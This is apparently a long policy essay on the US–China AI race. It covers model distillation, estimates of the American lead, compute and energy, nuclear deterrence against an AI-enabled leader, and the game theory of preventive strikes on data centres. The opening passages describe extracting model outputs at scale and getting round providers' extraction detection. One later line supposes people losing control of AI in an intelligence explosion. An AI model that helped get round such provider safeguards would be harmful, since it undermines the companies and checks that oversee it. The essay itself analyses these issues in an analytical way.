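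The scale of distillation is easier to see because American companies monitor their customers. Anthropic said in February 2026 that Chinese labs had drawn about 16 million exchanges from its models, about 13 million of them by MiniMax, a Shanghai company. In September it described an Alibaba campaign of 151 million exchanges, aimed at software engineering and long tasks. Several leading Chinese labs deny depending on distillation. ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect extraction. Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the data distillers harvest by 90 to 99 per cent.

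These defences may not last. A grey market resells access to Anthropic's Claude models through foreign intermediaries, and some sellers pass on their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Coding is particularly hard to protect, because a developer can see every edit a model makes and every test it runs. It is also the skill that matters most for automated AI research, where a lead would compound.

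Most Chinese companies also publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. This spreads progress quickly within China, because labs can build on each other's work, but it also helps American companies. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Bloomberg Businessweek article in Spanish, reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase run Chinese models on local servers. Polsia, a San Francisco start-up, cut its AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 a month by switching most of its work to a model from MiniMax. Every such customer reduces the revenue that American labs can reinvest in better models.

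The effect of theft is the hardest to measure. Spies could take a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) or the methods behind it. ChinaTalk lists this alongside researchers' gossip, but there is no reliable estimate of how many months theft has saved a rival. A rival that stole the weights would close most of the gap at once, though it would still need chips to run the model widely and to train a successor.

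Chinese labs also get round the chip shortage. Wang describes them scrambling to rent or smuggle American chips while Beijing, which wants them to buy domestic ones, imposes its own restrictions. Cheaper and better Chinese hardware could eventually end the shortage. In *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) found that Chinese chips were closing the gap on a range of measures but still faced major bottlenecks. Tom's Hardware lists Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT at 1,000 trillion operations a second in a common number format and Nvidia's Rubin at 35,000 trillion for dense workloads. Wang expects Chinese chips to need at least another decade to come close.

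If Washington could close most of these channels, the lead would grow, but only to a point. ChinaTalk estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if the follower gained nothing from following, which is near the bottom of the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic thinks possible.

### How large is the gap now?

Epoch AI and the US government both use test scores to estimate the American lead over China in months. For each Chinese model, Epoch AI finds how much earlier an American model reached the same score on Epoch's index. On this measure, the gap has averaged seven months since 2023 and ranged from four to 14.

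The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, released eight months earlier. CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from a large set of test results, assuming that a model's chance of solving a task depends only on the difference between the two. On this scale, OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds of solving a given task.

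That difference almost disappears on easy tests. The two models scored 100 and 97 per cent on a set of school mathematics problems, and 96 and 90 per cent on a set of graduate science questions. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which the model rewrites a program in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent and DeepSeek's model 44. DeepSeek's own results, on tests it chose, suggested a lag of about two months. Developers can train on public tests or pick those that suit them. Nobody outside CAISI had seen PortBench, and CAISI chose its tests before it saw any results, so its estimate of eight months is more trustworthy, although as a US agency it has its own interest in the comparison.

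Other estimates put the two countries nearly level. The Stanford AI Index concluded that the performance gap had "effectively closed". According to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026), Anthropic's best model led by 2.7 per cent in March 2026, and the two countries had traded first place several times since early 2025. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's calculation that the gap fell to 6 per cent in June, from 9 per cent in May and an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. In October the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 per cent.

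Percentages like these can make a substantial lead look trivial. In late 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 on Epoch's index and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145.3. The difference is less than 6 per cent, but at 14 points a year it represents more than seven months of progress. The zero on such an index is arbitrary, so percentage differences between scores have no fixed meaning. A test on which every model scores above 90 also cannot show a large gap. Bloomberg Businessweek met a similar problem when it asked seven American and Chinese models to build a website for an imaginary coffee shop. Most produced a fully working site, and the clearest difference was the price, which ranged from about $4 for an Alibaba model to $49 for Anthropic's Fable 5.

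The size of the lead also depends on which skill is measured. Bloomberg Businessweek judged that Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot released in July 2026, practically matched Anthropic's most advanced model. But British and American government testers found that it trailed the best American models in computer security. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached on average step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In 41 tasks on exploiting flaws in a web browser's code, Kimi K3 never managed to run commands of its own choosing, while the best American models did so in 20 tasks on average.

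An average across skills hides differences in the size of the lead from one skill to another. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) put that model six months behind the American frontier overall but only four months behind in computer security.

The same data can give different estimates of a lead in months. Epoch AI found that open-weight models, the best of which are usually Chinese, had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, and by 8 points on its index. At the earlier pace of 14 points a year, 8 points would take nearly seven months. Progress may have quickened, but part of the difference may also come from the method of converting points into months. Companies release models at irregular intervals, so a model's score usually falls between those of two earlier rivals. The analyst scaling01 explains that one can measure the gap from the release of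 the rival just above or just below, or fit a smooth line through the data. scaling01 prefers the smooth line because the other methods overstate or understate the gap.

These choices explain most of the gap between the lowest and highest estimates. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief in 2026 put the American lead at two to three months, close to what DeepSeek's own tests implied. Wang, who also cited the sevenfold advantage in compute, put it at six to nine months in November. The article uses its figure to argue that export controls have failed and that spreading AI through the economy matters more than building the best model, while Wang argues that the United States can pull further ahead. The evidence favours Wang's estimate. CAISI, Epoch AI and ChinaTalk used different methods and all arrived at between six and eight months. American labs often hold back their strongest models for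 months, so the true lead is more likely to be above that range than below it.

### Wider or narrower since 2023?

Measured in months, the gap between American and Chinese models is probably narrower than it was in 2023, but it has not shrunk steadily. According to The Cipher Brief, observers once assumed that America led by more than a year, which fits Epoch's maximum of 14 months. By January 2025 DeepSeek's R1 scored 139.3 on Epoch's index, only about 3 points below OpenAI's o1, which had come out a month earlier. The gap widened again later that year, when Gemini 3 Pro scored nearly 9 points higher than Qwen3-Max. Chinese labs closed in again during the summer of 2026, but by late November the best American model was far ahead on a different index. Part of that last jump arose because the firm behind the index had just added tests on which Chinese models do badly.

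The lead in computer security has also gone back and forth. The UK AI Security Institute found that leading open-weight models trailed by four to seven months in 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (Clark 2026, *Import AI 465*). In October, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* put the lag at six to seven months.

These changes are small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. Epoch's range for Qwen3-Max alone is 139.8 to 153.2 points, which spans nearly a year of progress at the recent pace. Changes of one or two months are therefore mostly noise, and a government can't reliably infer a trend from them.

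The lead may still have grown when measured in capability, though. A seven-month lag equals 3.5 points at 6 points a year, Epoch's rate for models without step-by-step reasoning, and about 8 points at 14 points a year. If the frontier moved at something like the slower rate before the autumn of 2024, the leader's advantage in points has grown while the lag in months has hardly changed, as in the sprint to monthly doubling but on a much smaller scale. A loop that only the leader could start would lengthen the lag itself, and the data do not yet show that.

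### Leads in other things

China's strongest positions are elsewhere. According to Wang, it has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of electricity capacity since 2020, compared with roughly 200 in the United States, and it has 39 nuclear plants under construction while the United States has none. The Cipher Brief reports that China installed 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, and that developers have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, told a US congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers aim to spread AI through manufacturing, health care and government services, not to build AGI.

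Such advantages last longer than a lead in models. A new model loses its edge in months, whereas a power station runs for decades and a factory full of robots continues to generate data and train engineers. Rivals also cannot copy either by querying it over the internet, as they sometimes can with a model. *Two Loops* (2026), from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, concerns the link between China's open models and its industrial strength. If wide use of AI improves factories, and better factories make further uses cheaper, China could have a compounding lead of its own, although a slower one.

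These strengths do not give China a lead in models, however. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry consumes almost two-thirds of it, and Qian argues that extra power cannot make up for missing chips and memory. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million monthly users, but ChatGPT has more than twice as many every week. How far success in factories or models leads to military power is a separate question, but the Cipher Brief article argues that fielding adequate AI quickly may matter more than owning the best.

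Electricity would become decisive if China solved its chip problem, because the United States already struggles to power its data centres. Wang used to think this made China more likely to win in the long run, but changed position over the past year as the compute gap kept widening. A government that gives more weight to power stations and robots than Wang now does could still expect the American lead to shrink, while Washington, which focuses on chips, expects it to grow. As long as both believe these forecasts, neither has a reason to force a confrontation now.

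## Can an AI lead become an advantage that cannot be undone?

A trailing power that expects to be behind for a few years can hope to catch up. It has much more to fear if the leader could turn its lead into a permanent, decisive strategic advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the claim that AI may reach a point after which the leader can hold or widen its lead indefinitely and turn it into a lasting global advantage. Karl Mueller, a contributor to the RAND collection, lists four things that enthusiasts expect AGI to give a state: attacking forces that no rival could stop, defences that would block even a large nuclear strike, explosive economic growth, and the ability to manipulate another country's politics. The first two matter most against a nuclear power such as China, because a country that can still destroy the leader's cities can refuse to obey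 it.

### The Gulf War comparison

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, an early forecast from June 2024 about systems that did not yet exist, makes the best-known case for a decisive advantage. It begins with the Gulf War of 1991, when Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition had about as many troops and tanks as Iraq, or fewer, yet it won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the result to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technology such as guided weapons, sensors and tank sights.

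If billions of AI scientists compressed a century of military progress into less than a decade, a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the coalition's lead over Iraq in the Gulf War. In a rapid intelligence explosion, a few months might be enough. Aschenbrenner thinks such a lead would be decisive even against nuclear weapons, because better sensors would find submarines, tiny drones would sabotage launchers, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile.

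If a century of military progress took place in a decade, each year of lead would be worth ten years of ordinary progress. A seven-month lead, about what the United States has now, would be worth roughly six years. To turn seven months into a 20-year gap, military technology would have to advance about 35 times as fast as usual. The comparison with the 1991 Gulf War also leaves out that the coalition's advantage lay in weapons that were already built and that crews already knew how to use. Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Even after its defeat, Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another 12 years, although the coalition had only set out to free Kuwait.

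*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, gives a later and more specific version of the argument. In its scenario, AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times faster by 2030, so the field makes a century of progress by 2040. The last of the US Navy's 12 planned Columbia-class missile submarines would not yet have gone on its first patrol, but the science would already be 50 years beyond the level once expected by the time that submarine retired.

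There is some evidence that AI can speed up research this much. In *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, point to the prediction of protein shapes. Accuracy on the hardest proteins rose from about 14 per cent in 1994 to 32 per cent in 2016. At that pace, it would not have reached AlphaFold's level until the 2070s. But a computer can learn protein shapes from data, whereas a submarine detector has to work in a real ocean. The OpenAI paper offers its tenfold figure as an illustration, and reports that experts disagree even about whether AI will speed up science. The two papers also share an author, Jason Pruet, so they are not independent.

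### What it would take to end nuclear deterrence

In his reply in the RAND collection, Fearon first asks what even a superintelligence could not do. If it could do anything, no policy could protect anyone and there would be nothing to discuss. But it would still lack information that nobody has. If a general tosses a coin in private to choose between two routes, even a superintelligent enemy can only guess, and will be wrong half the time.

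Nuclear weapons protect a state because they allow it to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating the enemy's army. To remove that protection, the leader would have to destroy its rival's whole arsenal in a surprise attack or stop almost every weapon the rival launched.

A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at almost the same time. Thousands of steps involving sensors, missiles and people would have to go right, and nobody can rehearse the whole operation against a real enemy. Fearon therefore doubts that AI could even estimate the chance of success reliably. He also cites Edward Geist, who argues that combining all the sensor data may be beyond any computer, and that the defender can always make the task harder by adding decoys.

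A strike meant to destroy all of a rival's weapons must be almost perfectly reliable. Suppose the trailing power has 300 weapons and a strike destroys each one with a probability of 99 per cent, independently of the others. The chance that none survives is only about 5 per cent. At 99.9 per cent per weapon, it rises to 74 per cent. To be 99 per cent sure of destroying them all, the attacker's chance of missing each weapon would have to be no more than about one in 30,000.

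Fearon thinks a near-perfect defence would be harder still. Some missiles can change course unpredictably, and decoys are cheap. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop other means of delivery, such as underwater drones released near a port or small bombs that agents smuggle in beforehand. Ukraine has smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences. If AI made submarines easy to find at sea, China could keep missile submarines in Lake Qinghai, beyond the reach of enemy ships.

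Fearon treats the strike and the shield separately, but a leader could combine imperfect versions of both. If the strike destroyed 99 per cent of the 300 weapons and a shield stopped 95 per cent of the rest, the leader would still face about a 14 per cent chance that at least one would get through and destroy a city. It would also have no good way to check those percentages beforehand. Still, the example shows that partial improvements add up, and that a trailing power cannot rely on its arsenal without maintaining it. Fearon's conclusion applies only to states that have taken care to make their forces hard to destroy.

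### Strength and risk

If neither route works, a larger economy or a better army does not let one nuclear power subdue another. A nuclear crisis is still like an auction, which Fearon contrasted with a wrestling match, and the weaker side can win by accepting more risk.

Suppose each side would lose 100 in a nuclear war. A government that would lose 2 by giving way should accept at most a 2 per cent risk of war to avoid giving way, while one that would lose 60 should accept up to 60 per cent. The first might be a leader that wants to dictate terms, and the second a trailing power facing the end of its independence. The trailing power should then be willing to accept a higher risk of war than the leader, whichever has the stronger military.

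If AI gave the leader a partial strike and a partial shield that cut its expected loss from 100 to 10, the leader would accept a 20 per cent risk over the same stake, but the trailing power would still outbid it. The leader would win the auction only if its expected loss fell below about 3.3.

The leader's strength matters more where survival is not at stake. Fearon expects that AI could help a state seize or hold marginal territory, much as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. The dispute over Taiwan is more dangerous because both powers care intensely about it, and Fearon lists it with Berlin and Cuba among the disputes in which the risk of nuclear war is greatest.

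### Why quick victories are rare

Even without nuclear weapons, superior intelligence would not guarantee an easy victory. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, gives the example of Germany's conquest of France in 1940, which depended on misleading the French and British about where the main attack would come. If they had understood sooner, they could have cut off the German army. AI might have identified the best plan available, but that plan could still have failed.

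The advantage of acting faster than people also has limits. In Ukraine, each side has answered the other's drones with jamming and nets, and systems on the front do not last long. An army that relied on AI would need a constant supply of new equipment, so its factories would limit what it could do. Mueller expects that integrating AGI widely into armies and economies would take more than a few years after it arrives, which would give rivals time to respond.

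Victory on the battlefield may not bring control either. The United States defeated the armies of Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the governments it wanted. Weisiger adds that nuclear powers have often struggled against countries without nuclear weapons, so even a nuclear monopoly might not settle everyday disputes. This argument is weaker if AI can police a conquered country. Aschenbrenner imagines robot police and mass surveillance that could detect every dissenter, a capability no occupier has ever had. Weisiger's examples are of little help in judging that possibility, but the leader would first have to conquer the country.

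The size of the lead also matters. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, object to the idea that there is one level of capability at which AI suddenly gives its owner control over everyone else. They suggest that AI at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 without dominating one at level 29. If so, the leader must be far ahead, not just first to reach AGI, and copying and theft make that difficult. They also cite estimates that AI companies reach only the second or third of five security levels, where the fifth is enough to stop a determined effort by a powerful state.

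Thresholds may still exist for particular skills. Pruet and colleagues give the example of military planning, where a trap that becomes visible only eight moves ahead always works against an opponent who looks seven moves ahead but fails against one who looks nine. A small improvement in planning could therefore bring a sudden advantage in some kinds of operation, though an opponent with nuclear weapons could still retaliate after falling into the trap.

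Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give two more reasons to doubt that a lead would become decisive, but neither should reassure the trailing power. The first is that rivals would sabotage or bomb a project that was about to succeed. This lowers the chance of a decisive advantage only if the trailing power acts, so it gives that power no reason to wait. The second is that an intelligence explosion would make people more likely to lose control of the AI. No state would then have the advantage, but the trailing power would still suffer a permanent loss. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call none of their points conclusive, but they judge a decisive advantage less likely than advocates of racing suppose.

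### Getting round the arsenal

A leader might try to disable nuclear weapons with cyber operations instead of a strike. Fearon accepts that AI might break into the systems that carry launch orders, or damage the weapons themselves, as the Stuxnet malware damaged Iranian centrifuges. The damage would probably be temporary, so the attacker would have to follow it quickly with bombing or the overthrow of the government. States can also disconnect these systems from outside networks and give crews printed tables of random codes. Weisiger thinks AI would have no reliable way into disconnected systems. It might sometimes get in, since Stuxnet reached machines without an internet connection. The simulated company network that American models attacked in government tests was a much easier target than a nuclear command system.

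Rendall and colleagues warn that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its systems. The attacker, in turn, can't be sure that its hidden access will work when it is needed. A frightened trailing power might also protect itself by handing launch decisions to a machine. The Soviet Union built a partly automated "dead hand" system, and Rendall and colleagues think that automation might appeal to weaker states that are falling behind. Automation would preserve deterrence but increase the danger of an accidental war.

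Subversion could weaken a country without provoking nuclear retaliation. Fearon takes the threat seriously, but expects AI propaganda to produce distrust and division more often than mass conversion. Weisiger argues that no message could persuade people to act against their core interests, and that they would come to suspect any message that suited the enemy. Generous and colleagues cite an experiment on Reddit in which AI changed strongly held opinions about 15 per cent of the time, far more often than people did. But changing a stranger's opinion online is much easier than turning an army against its government. A divided country could be much weaker for years and still control its own weapons.

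Economic dominance would take longer. Aschenbrenner thinks that AI and robots could raise growth to tens of per cent a year. If two economies start out equal and one grows by 30 per cent a year and the other by 5, the first will be more than eight times as large after a decade. Such a gap would give the leader great influence over trade and technical standards, though it would not make invasion safe. Mueller notes that governments also fear losing their position as a leading power. The gap will become this large only if the follower never gets the same technology. If the follower begins to grow at 30 per cent one year after the leader does, the leader's economy will stay about 24 per cent larger.

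The most serious reply to Fearon is that deterrence could erode slowly. Pruet and colleagues point out that AI might make important discoveries inside a data centre, where a rival could not see them. Suppose that 100 of the trailing power's warheads could reach the leader's cities today, and that secret advances in tracking halve the number every two years. After ten years only about three could get through. Three warheads would still do terrible damage, but the leader would accept a much higher risk of war than before. The trailing power might go on bargaining as if 100 could still get through, because no single advance would have alerted it to the change.

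Arsenals are slow to change. Generous and colleagues note that construction of the first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and that even modest changes to American warheads usually take a decade. They recommend preparing many means of retaliation that do not share the same weaknesses. They think constant innovation could probably always preserve the ability to inflict unacceptable damage, although it might start a destabilising arms race. They are writing about the United States, and a country with weaker AI could be less confident of inventing new weapons in time, but decoys and smuggled bombs do not require advanced AI. Slow erosion would end deterrence only if the trailing power failed to notice it or failed to respond for years. Pruet and colleagues worry that governments may already be putting off costly preparations because nobody knows how fast AI will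 change warfare, and they call the resulting calm a "false stability".

### What would the winner do?

Even if the leader cannot keep its advantage, it could try to use it while it lasts. In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, the writer Gwern asks what the United States would do if it reached AGI a year or two before China. China would see that AGI was possible and hurry to build its own. The United States could hack Chinese AI projects on a huge scale, seek international approval to bomb them, or share the technology in return for some concession. It could also simply enjoy a year of rapid growth until the Chinese systems arrived. Gwern doubts that a government would choose the drastic options, and doesn't think that asking the AI for a better idea counts as a plan.

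Gwern compares an AI lead to the American monopoly on the atomic bomb. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured bombing the Soviet Union, which might have preserved the monopoly, but Washington was never likely to do it. It did nothing that would have stopped the Soviet programme, and the monopoly lasted four years.

This weakens the case for waiting. In the earlier worked example, a year's delay raised the leader's yearly share from 0.68 to 0.76, which was worth 0.72 today because the better terms lasted forever. If the trailing power catches up after a year and gets the old terms back, the same delay is worth only about 0.07. A leader that receives 0.5 a year while it waits gives up 0.18, so it should settle at once. Waiting is worthwhile only if the leader uses its temporary strength to gain something that outlasts it, such as an agreement that the rival will still respect after catching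 up.

Aschenbrenner's answer to Gwern's question is to use the lead to obtain an international safety regime. His model is the American offer of help with peaceful nuclear technology in return for promises not to build bombs. But the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature only in 1968, when the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China already had bombs. It helped limit the number of nuclear states but did not preserve America's advantage over its main rivals. Aschenbrenner also proposes using part of the lead to make AI safe, which does not depend on dominating anyone.

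### Acting on a fear that may be wrong

On present evidence, a permanent AI advantage over a nuclear power that maintains its forces is unlikely. Fearon concludes that the fear of another state getting AGI first does not justify extreme measures. That conclusion helps keep the peace only if the trailing power shares it. Mueller argues that stability depends more on what leaders believe about AGI than on what it can do. Another contributor to the RAND collection, Miles Brundage, warns that a state that thinks its rival is about to neutralise its nuclear weapons may feel it has to strike first. Patell and Guest likewise think that governments might risk nuclear war to avoid what they see as a threat to their existence.

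The leader can make this fear worse by boasting. Mueller advises it not to exaggerate the military value of AGI when its rival is nervous, but admits that Washington has little control over the message. Companies and individuals have strong reasons to make dramatic claims, because these attract investment. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) say that an all-out race would be driven by the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Beijing may not share that expectation. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

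If they do come to share it, Fearon's argument may not reassure them. American planners should be reluctant to try a disarming strike because they cannot rehearse one. But Chinese planners cannot rehearse surviving such a strike, so they cannot prove that their weapons would still work afterwards.

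## When would the trailing power rather attack than wait?

Chinese planners who cannot prove that their weapons would survive an American strike have to consider what else might protect them. An American president could sincerely promise never to use superintelligence against China, but the promise would matter only once the United States was strong enough to break it with few consequences, and a later president might not feel bound by it. The worked example avoided this commitment problem by assuming that a signed settlement binds both sides.

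Without that assumption, deals that would benefit both powers fail. The two powers in the example share a benefit worth 1 a year, and the trailing power's chance of winning a war is about to fall from 0.4 to 0.3. The leader could offer the trailing power 0.4 a year for ever and keep 0.6. Both would gain from this deal, because fighting is worth only 0.32 a year to the trailing power and 0.48 to the leader. But next year fighting will be worth only 0.24 a year to the trailing power, so the leader could cut its payments to 0.24 and the trailing power would do no better by going to war. The trailing power can foresee this, so it gives the offer little weight.

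Fearon concluded in 1995 that a declining state may attack even if it never expects its rival to attack. It fears the peace it will have to accept once the rival is stronger. Delaney gives the example of Ukraine, which could trade territory for a ceasefire but could not be sure that Russia wouldn't take a little more a few years later. Treaties normally have some force, because a state that breaks one loses trade and military partners. A decisive strategic advantage would remove this check, since by definition no coalition could punish the state that had it.

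On this view, the problem is what the rival might do with its superintelligence. Delaney thinks that if the rival could guarantee to leave other countries alone, they would much prefer a share of the wealth from superintelligence to a nuclear war. The problem is more serious if superintelligence is likely to give the rival the advantage. Delaney put the chance at more than half for a country that developed superintelligence alone, while a reader who had studied the question replied that it was below 10 per cent.

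### The trailing power's calculation

The trailing power can decide whether to attack by comparing the most it could get from attacking now with the most it could get from waiting. Let *p*₁ be its chance of winning a war now, *p*₂ its chance next year, and *d* the share of the benefit that a war destroys. The whole stream of benefits is worth 10 today, so attacking now is worth 10 × *p*₁ × (1 − *d*).

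If it waits, the leader can pay for a quiet year by handing over all of this year's benefit, which is worth 1. The leader cannot bind itself beyond that. From next year it will pay only what a war would then be worth to the trailing power, and next year counts for 0.9 of this one. The trailing power therefore attacks when

10 × *p*₁ × (1 − *d*) > 1 + 9 × *p*₂ × (1 − *d*)

which simplifies to

(1 − *d*)(*p*₁ − 0.9 × *p*₂) > 0.1

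The left side is what the trailing power loses by letting its best moment to attack pass. The right side is one year's benefit as a fraction of the whole stream of benefits, which is the most the leader can give before the balance shifts.

The table applies this to a trailing power whose chance of winning today is 0.4. In the last two rows, the trailing power is also subjugated if it loses a war now or waits until it can no longer resist. Subjugation adds a loss of 2 on top of losing the benefit.

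| Chance of winning next year | Share war destroys | Subjugation | Value of attacking | Best value of waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 0.2 | none | 3.20 | 3.81 | wait |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | none | 3.20 | 3.16 | attack |
| 0 | 0.2 | none | 3.20 | 1.00 | attack |
| 0 | 0.8 | none | 0.80 | 1.00 | wait |
| 0 | 0.8 | loss of 2 | −0.40 | −0.80 | attack |
| 0 | 0.95 | loss of 2 | −1.00 | −0.80 | wait |

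A small fall in the trailing power's chance of winning does not lead to war, because the leader can compensate for it. If the chance drops to 0.39, a payment of about 0.39 this year is enough to prevent an attack. If it drops to 0.3, the leader would have to pay 1.04 but has only 1 to give, so the trailing power attacks.

The speed of the fall matters as much as its size. Suppose the trailing power's chance of winning a war declines from 0.4 to nothing over five years, by 0.08 a year. The leader can keep the peace throughout by giving it about 90 per cent of the benefit in the first year and 64 per cent in the fifth. If the chance falls by only 0.1, but all in one year, even giving it the whole benefit would not prevent an attack. Powell (2006) traced several apparently different causes of war to large, rapid shifts in power that current benefits cannot offset.

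Few leaders would be so generous. If the leader keeps half the benefit while it waits, the trailing power attacks once it expects its chance to fall below 0.375 next year. The drop from 0.4 to 0.3 that makes waiting most valuable to the leader is then also large enough to start the war, so the case for delay is much weaker than it looks from the leader's side.

If the loser gets nothing, the trailing power attacks as long as war would destroy less than three quarters of the prize. Adding a loss of 2 for subjugation raises this limit to nine tenths. Attacking is then worth 4 × (1 − *d*) − 1.2, since the trailing power still has a 60 per cent chance of losing, while waiting is worth at best 1 − 1.8. If the loss from subjugation is more than about 3.3, a third of the value of the prize, the trailing power would attack even if war destroyed the whole prize, because it would still have a 40 per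 cent chance of staying independent.

These figures count only the damage to the disputed prize, but a nuclear war would also destroy cities. Suppose the destruction of cities is as bad as losing the whole prize, which is worth 10, and the war also destroys a fifth of the prize. The trailing power would then attack only if it thought subjugation worse than a loss of 26, or more than two and a half times as bad as the destruction of cities. Fear of subjugation has less effect than one might expect because the trailing power would probably lose the war, so attacking would give it little protection.

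A very weak power does not attack either. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, a power whose chance of winning today is below 0.125 would rather enjoy one more year and then lose everything. Dread of subjugation hardly changes this. If the chance is below one in ten, no amount of dread would make the power attack, because a war it would very likely lose would only bring defeat a year sooner. The dangerous time is therefore while the trailing power could still do fairly well in a war but expects that to end soon.

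### A strike instead of a war

The trailing power has a more limited option than a war for the whole prize. It could bomb the leader's data centres and chip factories, or launch cyberattacks on them, and hope that the fighting ends there. Data centres are already military targets. Iran bombed Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence would invite an attack of this kind. Those who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are well informed and care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman adopt these assumptions without claiming that the first is true. They reason that a nuclear-armed rival would then see an American project as a threat to its existence and might risk war to stop it. The rival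 would have to act before the project succeeded, because afterwards it could no longer resist.

Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the leader to escape this danger. The rival might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but a government that ignorant would give the leader no reason to race. The leader might hide its project, but the project would probably be too big to hide. Or the rival might believe it could still win, which requires a close race, so the leader loses this last protection as its lead grows.

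They think a rival might expect to contain the conflict after a limited attack, especially one using only conventional weapons or hacking. Such an attack is more likely than an all-out war because the attacker can hope that Washington would not answer with its full nuclear force. They cite China's recent nuclear build-up as a reason to doubt its official policy of never using nuclear weapons first, but a conventional strike would not breach that policy anyway.

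The example gives a sense of what a limited strike would have to achieve. Suppose that waiting would again end in subjugation next year, with a loss of 2. If the strike works, it stops the shift in power for good, and the trailing power keeps 0.32 a year, worth 3.2 in all. If the strike fails, the trailing power gets nothing this year and falls under the leader's control next year, which is worth −1.8. Waiting is worth −0.8 at best. With *q* as the chance that the strike works and *C* as the cost of retaliation, the strike is the better choice when

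5*q* > 1 + *C*

If the trailing power faced no risk of retaliation, a strike with a little over a one in five chance of working would be worth trying. If the strike carried a 10 per cent risk of a nuclear exchange, which would mean a loss of 10 for the trailing power, it would need a 40 per cent chance of working. If the risk of an exchange were 40 per cent, even a strike that was certain to work would be no better than waiting.

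Fear of an irreversible loss matters far more here than in all-out war, because a successful strike prevents the loss altogether. If the loss from subjugation were 10 instead of 2, the trailing power would accept that 40 per cent risk of a nuclear exchange for a strike with only a 41 per cent chance of working.

All this assumes that the damage is permanent, but destroyed data centres can be rebuilt, and many people would still know how to train a model. With the smaller loss of 2, a strike that delayed subjugation by two years would gain the trailing power only about 0.2, even if it were sure to work and nobody retaliated. A delay is worth much more to a power that can use it to overtake. American models lead by about seven months, so a strike that set American labs back by two years while Chinese labs kept working would put China ahead. But a power only seven months behind has less reason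 to think that it is about to lose everything.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that such a strike would happen. They find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something apparently harmless, and they note that eliminating the rival's programme may not be feasible. But they think a government might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if the alternative were a rival with a decisive advantage. The Soviet missiles in Cuba had only one plausible use, whereas a data centre that trains a model for military planning looks much like one that answers customers' questions. This makes it harder for a government to persuade its own generals and public that the danger justifies a war.

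### How likely is a preventive attack?

The most detailed assessment is Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They treat the matter as a political question and consider three scenarios in which, if rapid progress towards AGI continued, the pressure to act early might lead to war. They judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, and find a war to preserve a monopoly on AGI more likely than a war to prevent one. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both findings.

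Their framework, which Clark (2025) quotes in *Import AI 430*, has four variables: the nature of the expected shift in power, how well preventive strategies would work, what they would cost, and how inevitable conflict with the rival seems. Conflict here includes a rival that never attacks but makes extreme demands once it is stronger, which is the peace that Fearon's declining state fears. The danger is greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages quickly, and to favour whoever is first for a long time. Leaders who also thought they could use force without starting a general war "might roll the iron dice".

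The first three variables correspond roughly to terms in the calculation above. Together, the framework and the calculation set demanding conditions for an attack. The trailing power must expect a large, rapid shift in power and believe that its loss would be permanent. It needs a strike that would probably work, good enough intelligence to know where and when to strike, and some confidence that it could bear the retaliation. It must also see no promise it could rely on.

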